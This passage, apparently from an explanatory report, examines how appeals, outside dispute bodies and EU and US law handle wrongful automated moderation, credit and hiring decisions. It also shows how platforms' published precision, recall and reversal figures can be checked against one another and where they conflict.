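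Let *e* be the second reviewer's error rate on all acceptable posts, and *e*₁ its error rate on those the first review wrongly rejected. For this purpose, the two reviews are independent if *e*₁ = *e*. The further *e*₁ rises above *e*, the more the second review repeats the first one's errors. A platform can measure both rates by mixing known wrongful rejections with other acceptable posts and sending them all through its appeals process, with the original verdicts hidden from the reviewer.

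Whether a review can correct a mistake depends on who does it and what they can see.

| Second review | Mistakes it can correct | Mistakes it will probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same post | Random variation between runs | Almost all others |
| Different model, same post | Quirks of the first model | Missing context, shared misreadings of the rule |
| Person with the post and the rule | Also shortcuts, such as reacting to one word | Missing context, errors in staff guidance |
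| Person who also has the thread and the user's explanation | Also missing context | Errors in staff guidance |
| Outside body with the same file | Also errors in staff guidance | Anything that depends on facts missing from the file |

The Board makes the same point about the top row, saying it doesn't consider an appeal effective if it runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". Language models do sometimes give different results with the same inputs, but that hardly makes the appeal fairer, because it favors people who keep appealing. If a model wrongly rejects a post in nine runs out of ten, someone who could appeal seven times would have a 52% chance of winning. Someone whose post deserved removal would have the same chance if the model rejected it equally often.

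Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and Constantin, drawing on a *New York Times* report, describes the appeal as automated. A week later, Meta rejected it and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Meta says its older tools made the ban, but that doesn't explain why the appeal failed to catch the mistake.

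The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so EU law gave them more rights than Meta's message suggested. Under Article 20, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Platforms must also give users a reasoned answer and tell them about out-of-court dispute settlement. Meta broke these rules if its software decided the appeal alone or if its notice didn't mention out-of-court settlement.

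The law may still not guarantee that a person reads each appeal. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the word "supervision" seems to allow staff a higher-level role, such as overseeing the system, without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could let AI prepare most decisions while staff check samples. An employee who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour, by contrast, would take part in each decision but add little to it. If the appeal also returns only a yes or no, the user can't tell how closely a person reviewed it.

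The Board recommends prioritizing human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation leads to a permanent ban. Stored scores would help a platform find cases near its threshold, but they shouldn't be the only way to choose cases for review. A post from a hacked account or a quoted threat may score 0.99, so a permanent ban deserves human review even when the score is high.

### Putting a wrong decision right

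Winning an appeal should undo all the effects of the original decision. In a Romanian case, TikTok suspended an account over a post it considered hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike, which might otherwise have contributed to a later ban.

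A user who loses an appeal should at least learn why. If the answer is again "breaks our rules", the beekeeper can't tell whether the reviewer considered and rejected the explanation about wasps or never read it. A reply such as "We accept that you meant wasps, but our rule covers threats to animals" would help them decide whether to take the case further.

Platforms can also destroy the evidence before anyone outside sees it. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. A user may have six months to go to Appeals Centre Europe, which then takes 65 days on average. A platform would therefore have to keep the disputed material for about eight months to allow a typical late case to finish, and restrict access to it, particularly if it contains other people's data.

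### Outside review in the EU

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified bodies that are independent of the platforms. The platforms pay most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. The centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 shows how often this happens.

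| Type of decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. Including defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't supply the file.

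Users who disputed account bans fared worst. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about bans, but had decided fewer than 150 of them on the content by the end of March 2026. It overturned 35% of those bans, compared with 52% for removed posts. This could mean that platforms take more care over bans, or equally that they mostly sent the Centre files in which the violation was obvious. The 35% can't be applied to the remaining disputes, which make up more than 97% of the total.

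The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and says platforms are often "unable or unwilling" to provide it. Some say they can't find it, even though the user has supplied all the details the Centre and the platforms agreed were necessary. Others send the text of the user's profile, which is little use. Some argue that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, which the Centre disputes. A user who was told only "breaks our rules" can't supply the post themselves, because they don't know which one to send.

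The Hansons' case appears to fall within the Centre's scope, which has included fraud since December 2025. But Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%, so if the Hansons had complained, they would probably have won by default and received a recommendation that Meta was free to ignore. The Centre would not have taken Rodney's kind of case even in Europe, because it doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material.

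YouTube gave a different reason for not cooperating. A spokesperson told reporters that the Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data", according to Black Belt News Network. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a deleted video may show people who never agreed to let anyone else see it, and sending it to an insecure organisation could harm them. In October 2025, Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that the Centre had received no content from the company and had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first files. It still maintains that the law doesn't cover comments.

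*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of the nine certified bodies. The Berlin-based User Rights found 84.4% of the platform decisions in its completed cases unjustified. But in cases about restricted content where the platform had to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time, which is a better guide to the quality of the disputed decisions. Two of the paper's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both employers benefit if platforms invest in dispute settlement.

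TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform before deciding a case, and platforms reversed themselves at that point in 35.8% of completed cases. This suggests that in many internal appeals the platform had not collected the explanation or had not taken it seriously, although some platforms may have given way just to avoid a dispute.

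### The Oversight Board and a permanent ban

The Oversight Board can normally review Meta's decisions about posts but not its account bans. In June 2026 it decided its first ban case, which Meta had sent to the Board as a pilot. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a target over a female journalist's face.

The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe and credible, but it criticised almost everything Meta had done before the ban. Meta reviewed the threatening posts only after the journalist complained through employees she knew, which most users can't do. Over the previous year the company had removed other posts and restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board doubted that this would change the behaviour of someone whose violations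 were in ordinary posts. It suggested that a temporary ban on posting might work better and would give Meta an option between a mild penalty and a permanent one.

The case is weak evidence of how accurate Meta's bans usually are, because Meta chose it, the violations were clear, and the account holder neither appealed nor made a statement. In this pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations, which it expects to make in later cases. Among other things, it wants banned users to keep access to the reasons for their ban and to learn what part automation played.

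### Rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions beyond social media. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them request meaningful information about the logic involved.

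In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Before the ruling, organisations could hope to avoid these duties by splitting the work. The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score, and the credit agency that produced the score could say it had decided nothing. The court's reasoning could also apply to a company that grades job applicants in the EU, if employers rely on its grades heavily enough.

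In February 2025, the court in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) further defined what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but just sending her the formula wouldn't be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

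Telling a rejected person what would have changed the decision can reveal how close it was without disclosing the score. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €1,400 a month and tells them that €1,450 would have been enough. The applicant now knows that the case was borderline, that income mattered and what evidence might change the result. If the lender recorded their income wrongly, they also have grounds for an appeal.

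Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation made using the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk fields include employment and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Ordinary content moderation isn't one of them.

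The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify and regulate these systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But under the amended Article 111, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027, including every hiring tool now in use, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On this wording, a rejected applicant can't rely on Article 86 yet, and may never be able to if the employer keeps the same software without major changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

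The same omnibus did not amend the Digital Services Act or the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make it clearer that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The United States has no equivalent general right, but lenders there have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a score from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that counted against the applicant. The applicant can get a free copy of the report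 and dispute any errors in it. These laws make it much easier to find out whether a refusal rested on a mistake, but they don't give the applicant a right to have the lender reconsider.

### Job applicants

People in the US who are refused a credit card usually learn why, but job applicants may not, even after a hundred rejections. Employers must warn applicants before rejecting them because of an outside agency's background check, but no general federal law requires employers to explain a low ranking or reconsider an application.

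Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He had no way to appeal, so he sued. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs are now asking to represent several nationwide groups in claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

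Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026. It argues that a court would have to examine the jobs one by one, because each employer made its own decisions. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections, and that the expert received data without ages and so didn't analyse age. Judge Rita Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

One of Workday's arguments depends on how little applicants are told. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that used at least one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that didn't. They said that employers in both groups either rejected them or didn't reply. Workday argues that this weakens their case. But applicants would describe the same outcomes even if the AI had doubled their chance of rejection, because a rejection email looks the same whatever caused it. To test the claim, an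 expert would need applicants' ages and would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

If a duty to give reasons had required each rejection to record whether the software graded the applicant and whether anyone read the application, both sides in this dispute could have settled years ago who belonged in the group. Employers who object to the expense of personal feedback for hundreds of applicants could send a line generated from the log, such as "our software rated your skills match as low and no recruiter opened your application", which would cost almost nothing. Employers may also object that feedback invites lawsuits, and it certainly would invite some, but some of those would be justified.

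### The cost of human review

Human review of appeals takes far less work than human review of every decision, because few people appeal. The filter described earlier rejects 18,900 posts a day, 9,900 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly rejected authors and 2% of the correctly rejected ones appeal, the platform receives 675 appeals a day. At ten minutes per appeal, it needs about 19 reviewers, each reading for six hours a day. If they recognise 90% of the mistakes appealed, they restore about 446 posts a day.

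But 446 is only 4.5% of the day's wrongful rejections. Appeals can't make up for a poor filter, and they favour people with the time and confidence to complain. After a successful appeal, a platform can search for similar rejections and check those too. The score, the rule and the part of the post that triggered the filter would help it find them.

The cost of each correction is

*c* / (*q* × *s*),

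where *c* is the cost of one review, *q* the share of appealed decisions that are wrong and *s* the share of those that reviewers recognise. Suppose a careful review of an account ban costs €7.50, one in ten appealed bans is wrong and reviewers spot 90% of them. Each restored account then costs about €83. That may be too much for a deleted joke, but it's very little beside a business with nearly a million followers.

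Some scholars question whether a human should make the final decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers several arguments for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and finds that none justifies it in general. Huq would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". One of the examples is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using an effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

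Calibration would help with many of the problems in earlier sections, but it can't replace an appeal, because even perfect calibration doesn't show which rejections are wrong. Huq also retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected because one official took the trouble to look into it. The correction depended on a fresh look at the facts, which a machine could sometimes provide too if it received new evidence and had the authority to change the result.

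AI companies face the same choice when they ban users. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would lead to 114,000 appeals if 1% of the account holders appealed. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 28,500 hours, which is about six months of work for 38 full-time reviewers. The number of appeals could be much higher, because someone who opens accounts in bulk can also use AI to write appeals in bulk.

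The evidence in these appeals may be a private conversation, perhaps including medical or legal questions, which the reviewer has to read to judge whether the ban was fair. The company could ask for the user's permission when they appeal and show the reviewer only the flagged exchange at first. In the EU, Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act probably don't cover such bans, since they apply to services that make users' content public. The GDPR may help if the ban was fully automated and seriously affected the person, for instance by cutting off a tool they need for work.

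## What published error figures and appeal counts can show

An appeal tests one decision, so outsiders who want to judge a whole filter depend mostly on what its operator publishes. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a transparency report every six months, but until recently each chose its own format and measures of error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025.

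### The platforms' own figures

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that eight social media platforms reported. YouTube reported separate figures for ads. The last column, which is not in the reports, shows the base rate that the other three figures imply if the platform calculated them all from the same items.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
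| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none possible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

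Facebook's figures can all be true if violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million items break the rules, Facebook's filters catch 520, miss 480 and wrongly reject about 22. That is about 502 errors in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, which would mean catching 15 of every 10,000 violating items. A filter that accepted everything would have had almost exactly the same accuracy. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If most of them were automated, a recall that low would imply some 17 billion violating items, which is hardly credible. The recall figure probably measures something narrower, but nobody outside the company can tell what.

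The implied base rates come from adding up the two kinds of error. Let *b* be the base rate, *A* the accuracy, *P* the precision and *r* the recall. The filter misses *b*(1 − *r*) of all items. Its correct rejections, *br*, are a share *P* of all its rejections, so its wrongful rejections are *br*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together the errors make up 1 − *A*, which gives

*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

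On this calculation, about 96% of the items behind TikTok's figures broke the rules, compared with under 1% of those behind Facebook's. TikTok may have tested its filters on posts the filters had already flagged, and Facebook on something closer to everything users post. Ranking TikTok's 0.976 above Facebook's 0.96 makes little sense, since precision can fall from 91% to 8% when only the base rate changes.

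Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe a single filter, whatever the base rate. A filter with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 0.89, even if nearly every item it checked was violating, but Snapchat reported 0.84. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over several classifiers or countries, in which case they needn't be consistent with each other.

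The template allows all this because it sets no formula or test sample, although it does require platforms to describe their methods and justify their choice of indicators. It also calls for the recall of "automatically removed content", even though recall depends on the violating content that a filter did not remove.

Platforms also have to break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Even if every platform complied fully, the figures wouldn't cover Arabic, where Meta's terrorism filters reportedly performed badly, because it isn't an official EU language.

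Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. Facebook's EU figure of 96% implies that 4% of removals were wrong, less than half the global rate. The rates may differ because the EU figure covers only automated moderation while the global ones cover all removals, or because European posts are easier to judge. Meta also said it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted. That is compatible with one removal in ten being wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

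A short failure can also go unnoticed in a half-year average. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If wrongful removals doubled for one week in 26, a precision of 96% would fall to about 95.9%, which still rounds to 96%.

### Are the missing metrics still missing?

Davy criticises the Digital Services Act for requiring counts of removals and appeals rather than "evaluation metrics" such as precision, recall and prevalence (the share of viewed content that breaks the rules). Davy notes one exception, the Act's requirement to report "indicators of accuracy", but considers the information platforms had supplied under it essentially meaningless.

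The complaint seems to conflict with the template because the Commission added precision, recall and a measure of users' exposure to violating content there. The Act itself names none of these. Davy thought they were unlikely to appear in the ordinary reports, which has proved too pessimistic. Davy also objects that the template doesn't define the metrics, and the table above supports that objection. The required figures cover only automated systems, though platforms may add information about the accuracy of their human reviewers.

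The template is still an improvement on earlier reporting. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, gave only one indicator of accuracy, an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1%. This was the share of automated removals on Facebook and Instagram that Meta later reversed. Meta warned that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

### Two counts of the same decisions

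Platforms report their decisions twice, as totals in their transparency reports and as individual entries in the EU's database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), matching categories would allow the totals to be checked against the entries. Trujillo and colleagues made that comparison. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

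| Service | Actions in the report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch is in the opposite direction, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated, which casts some doubt on the database's overall share of automated decisions.

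Trujillo and colleagues stress that they can't tell from the mismatches what caused them. Platforms may have made mistakes, counted differently or used different cut-off dates. The researchers also can't say which count is right. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion entries from around the 2024 European elections and found that early concerns about the database had persisted a year after its launch.

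These gaps affect error rates because every rate needs a denominator. Dividing YouTube's reversals by its database entries gives a rate more than 170 times as high as dividing them by the figure in its report. Platforms can also revise their figures. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original after about a month, so anyone quoting a figure should say which version it comes from.

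### What an overturn rate measures

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The 30% covers only decisions that people chose, for their own reasons, to appeal, so it doesn't show what share of all decisions were wrong.

In the million-post example, the platform reversed 446 of the 675 decisions that users appealed each day, an overturn rate of 66%. If spammers started appealing automatically, so that 10% of correctly rejected authors appealed instead of 2%, the platform would still reverse 446 decisions, but out of 1,395, and the overturn rate would fall to 32%. The filter would not have changed, and 52% of its rejections would be wrong in both cases.

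Facebook's figures on posts that Meta removed in the EU in the first half of 2025 show how much appeal behaviour can vary between rules.

| Rule | Removed | Complaints | Restored | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
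| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta restored the same share of removals under its cybersecurity and hateful-conduct rules, but the overturn rate, the share of complaints that succeeded, was much higher for cybersecurity. The overturn rates differ because complaints equalled 21% of removals for hateful conduct but under 3% for cybersecurity. Neither the overturn rate nor the share of removals restored gives the true error rate, because nobody rechecked the removals that went unchallenged.

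A change over time can still be a useful warning. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more acceptable posts, but it doesn't show how many more.

Outside bodies see an even more selective set of cases, because the people who bring them know the bodies exist and think a complaint is worth the effort. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That rate may also include cases the platform lost only because it sent no file. Such cases made up most of the Appeals Centre's later decisions.

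### Reversals as a minimum

Appeals are more useful for finding the minimum number of errors a filter could have made. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta show how to find this minimum from two numbers that every platform has.

Let *D* be the number of removals in some group, *F* the unknown number that were wrong, and *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If every reversed removal was wrong, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, so *R* ≤ *F*. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes. If they are at most a share ε of the total, then

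*F* ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*.

Suppose the platform has promised a precision of at least 97%, which leaves an error budget *B* of 3%. It has broken the promise if (1 − ε) × *R*/*D* is greater than *B*. Rearranging gives the condition

ε < 1 − *B* × *D*/*R*.

In the researchers' example, a platform promises to make no more than 30,000 errors in removing 1,000,000 posts, then reverses 47,000 of the removals. By reversing them, it has admitted to 17,000 more errors than it promised to allow. It could have kept its promise only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were themselves mistaken, which it could hardly offer as a defence.

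*R* can't exceed *F*, no matter who appeals. If only confident, well-informed people do, *R* will be smaller than it might have been. The platform also doesn't have to wait for the six-month complaint period to end. In the example, the count passes 30,000 once 64% of the reversals have arrived, and later ones can only add to it.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal has to concern one of the removals in *D*, and the platform must count it only once. Dividing this month's reversals by this month's removals doesn't work, because some of the reversals belong to earlier removals.
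- The second review has to use the same evidence, policy and standard as the first. If the beekeeper wins by explaining that "they" were wasps, the reviewer has decided on new evidence, and the reversal doesn't count.
- The platform needs a believable upper limit for ε, or it can publish the break-even value, such as 36.2%, and let readers judge.
- The platform must have set the target for this group of removals before it knew the results.

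When the check finds a breach, Agarwal and colleagues advise starting with whether the first condition failed. A platform's list of restored posts may include bulk restorations, such as those made after a faulty update, as well as successful appeals. Counting the bulk restorations would make the filter look worse than the successful appeals alone would.

Most of Facebook's published figures fail the same condition, because the complaints and restorations can relate to removals in earlier periods. The automation overturn rate is better, because Meta took automated removals from January to June 2025 and followed them until the end of July. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. If every restoration corrected an error, at least 10.7% of the automated removals of English posts were wrong. Facebook's later precision figure of 96%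 implies that only 4% of removals were wrong. For the English figure to be that low, about 63% of the restorations would have to have been made for reasons other than correcting an error. The 96% covers the following half-year and may include accounts as well as posts, so this doesn't refute it, but it's a good reason to ask how Meta calculated it.

### A ceiling on recall

User reports can limit recall in the same way. Let *C* be the number of posts that a filter accepted and the platform later removed after a user reported them. If at most a share δ of those later removals were mistaken, the filter missed at least (1 − δ) × *C* violating posts. With *T* for the number of correct removals,

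recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + (1 − δ) × *C*).

Nobody knows *T* exactly, but it can't exceed *D*. With 1,000,000 removals, 140,000 confirmed reports and δ set to zero, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from the upper limit on *T* lowers the maximum recall to 87.2%. A platform aiming for 95% recall has therefore missed its target, unless more than 60% of the 140,000 removals that followed reports were mistakes.

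Replacing *T* with an audit's best estimate of correct removals may not give a true ceiling on recall. Suppose a filter makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses five posts, so its recall is 95.2%. If an audit estimates its precision at 95%, the formula gives a ceiling of 95.0%, which is below the true recall.

The calculation also has to include every system that removes violating posts, or recall will look lower than it was. If hash matching had correctly removed another million posts that the platform left out of *D*, the ceiling would be 93.5% instead of 87.7%.

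### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform that audits a sample of its removals might try to use the audit to detect problems. Suppose the audit finds, with 95% confidence, that at most 2.5% of a million removals, or 25,000, were wrong. If the platform has already reversed 47,000 of those removals, the two figures clearly conflict.

Agarwal and colleagues, who first built this check themselves, explain that it tests the audit rather than the filter. There are at least as many errors as genuine reversals, so if the genuine reversals exceed the audit's upper limit on errors, that limit was too low. This should happen at most 5% of the time if the audit works properly.

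Now suppose the filter gets much worse, and 10% of its removals are wrong instead of 2%. A sound audit will detect the change, and its upper limit might rise to 12%. Reversals can't exceed 10%, so the alarm doesn't go off. It wouldn't go off at 30% either. When it does go off, the likely cause is a faulty audit or mismatched records. Finding those faults is worthwhile, but to learn whether the filter is good enough, the platform has to compare reversals with a fixed target.

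### When the check finds nothing

A check that finds no breach of the error budget is almost no evidence of a filter's quality. The filter in the earlier example gets 52% of its rejections wrong, but the platform reverses only 446 of 18,900 rejections, or 2.4%. A check that compares this reversal rate with an error budget of 3% would find no breach.

The recall ceiling can be just as loose. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 190,252 Facebook posts after people challenged its decision to leave them up. Compared with 23.8 million removals, those misses imply a recall of at most about 99%, but Facebook reported a recall of 52% for the following six months.

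Sometimes too few removals can be appealed for the check to find a breach of the error budget. If users can appeal only 20,000 of a million removals, measured reversals can never exceed 2%, so they will stay within a 3% budget however many errors the filter makes. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to call such results "uninformative" and not count them as passes. The check also protects people unevenly, because it is least likely to detect errors against those who rarely appeal.

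A platform could also lower its minimum error rate by granting fewer appeals. If it turned down half of the 446 successful ones, the rate would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, even though more wrongful rejections would stand. The number of successful appeals would also fall, without anyone intending it, if reviewers misapplied a rule in the same way as the filter. A drop in reversals therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as progress.

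### A target to measure against

Agarwal and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, with no tests on real records, and they accept that reversals may be too rare to exceed any platform's budget. Their method also needs the platform to set a precision target in advance. EU law requires platforms to publish the precision they achieved but not to state a target beforehand, so there is no target to check the reversals against.

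The law also allows a platform to define accuracy as the share of its decisions that it didn't reverse, much as Meta's old overturn rate did, so comparing that figure with the reversals would be circular. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms publish a target for each kind of content, set independently of appeals. Platforms would be tempted to set targets too low to miss, so the researchers propose requiring them to publish the targets they use internally. That would help, although a company might lower its internal targets too if it knew they would become public.

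A filter's stored scores could serve as a target for its error rate without the platform making any new promise. If the scores are calibrated, 100,000 removals scored 0.99 should include about 1,000 mistakes. If the platform reverses 3,000 of them on appeal, either the scores are too high or about two-thirds of the reversals were wrong. The filter produced the scores before anyone appealed, so the platform can't adjust the prediction afterwards to fit the result. An auditor with the scores and the reversals could run this test at every score level, including the highest, where Chow's rule would never send a post to a reviewer. Outsiders can't run it because neither the EU's template nor its database has a field for the score.
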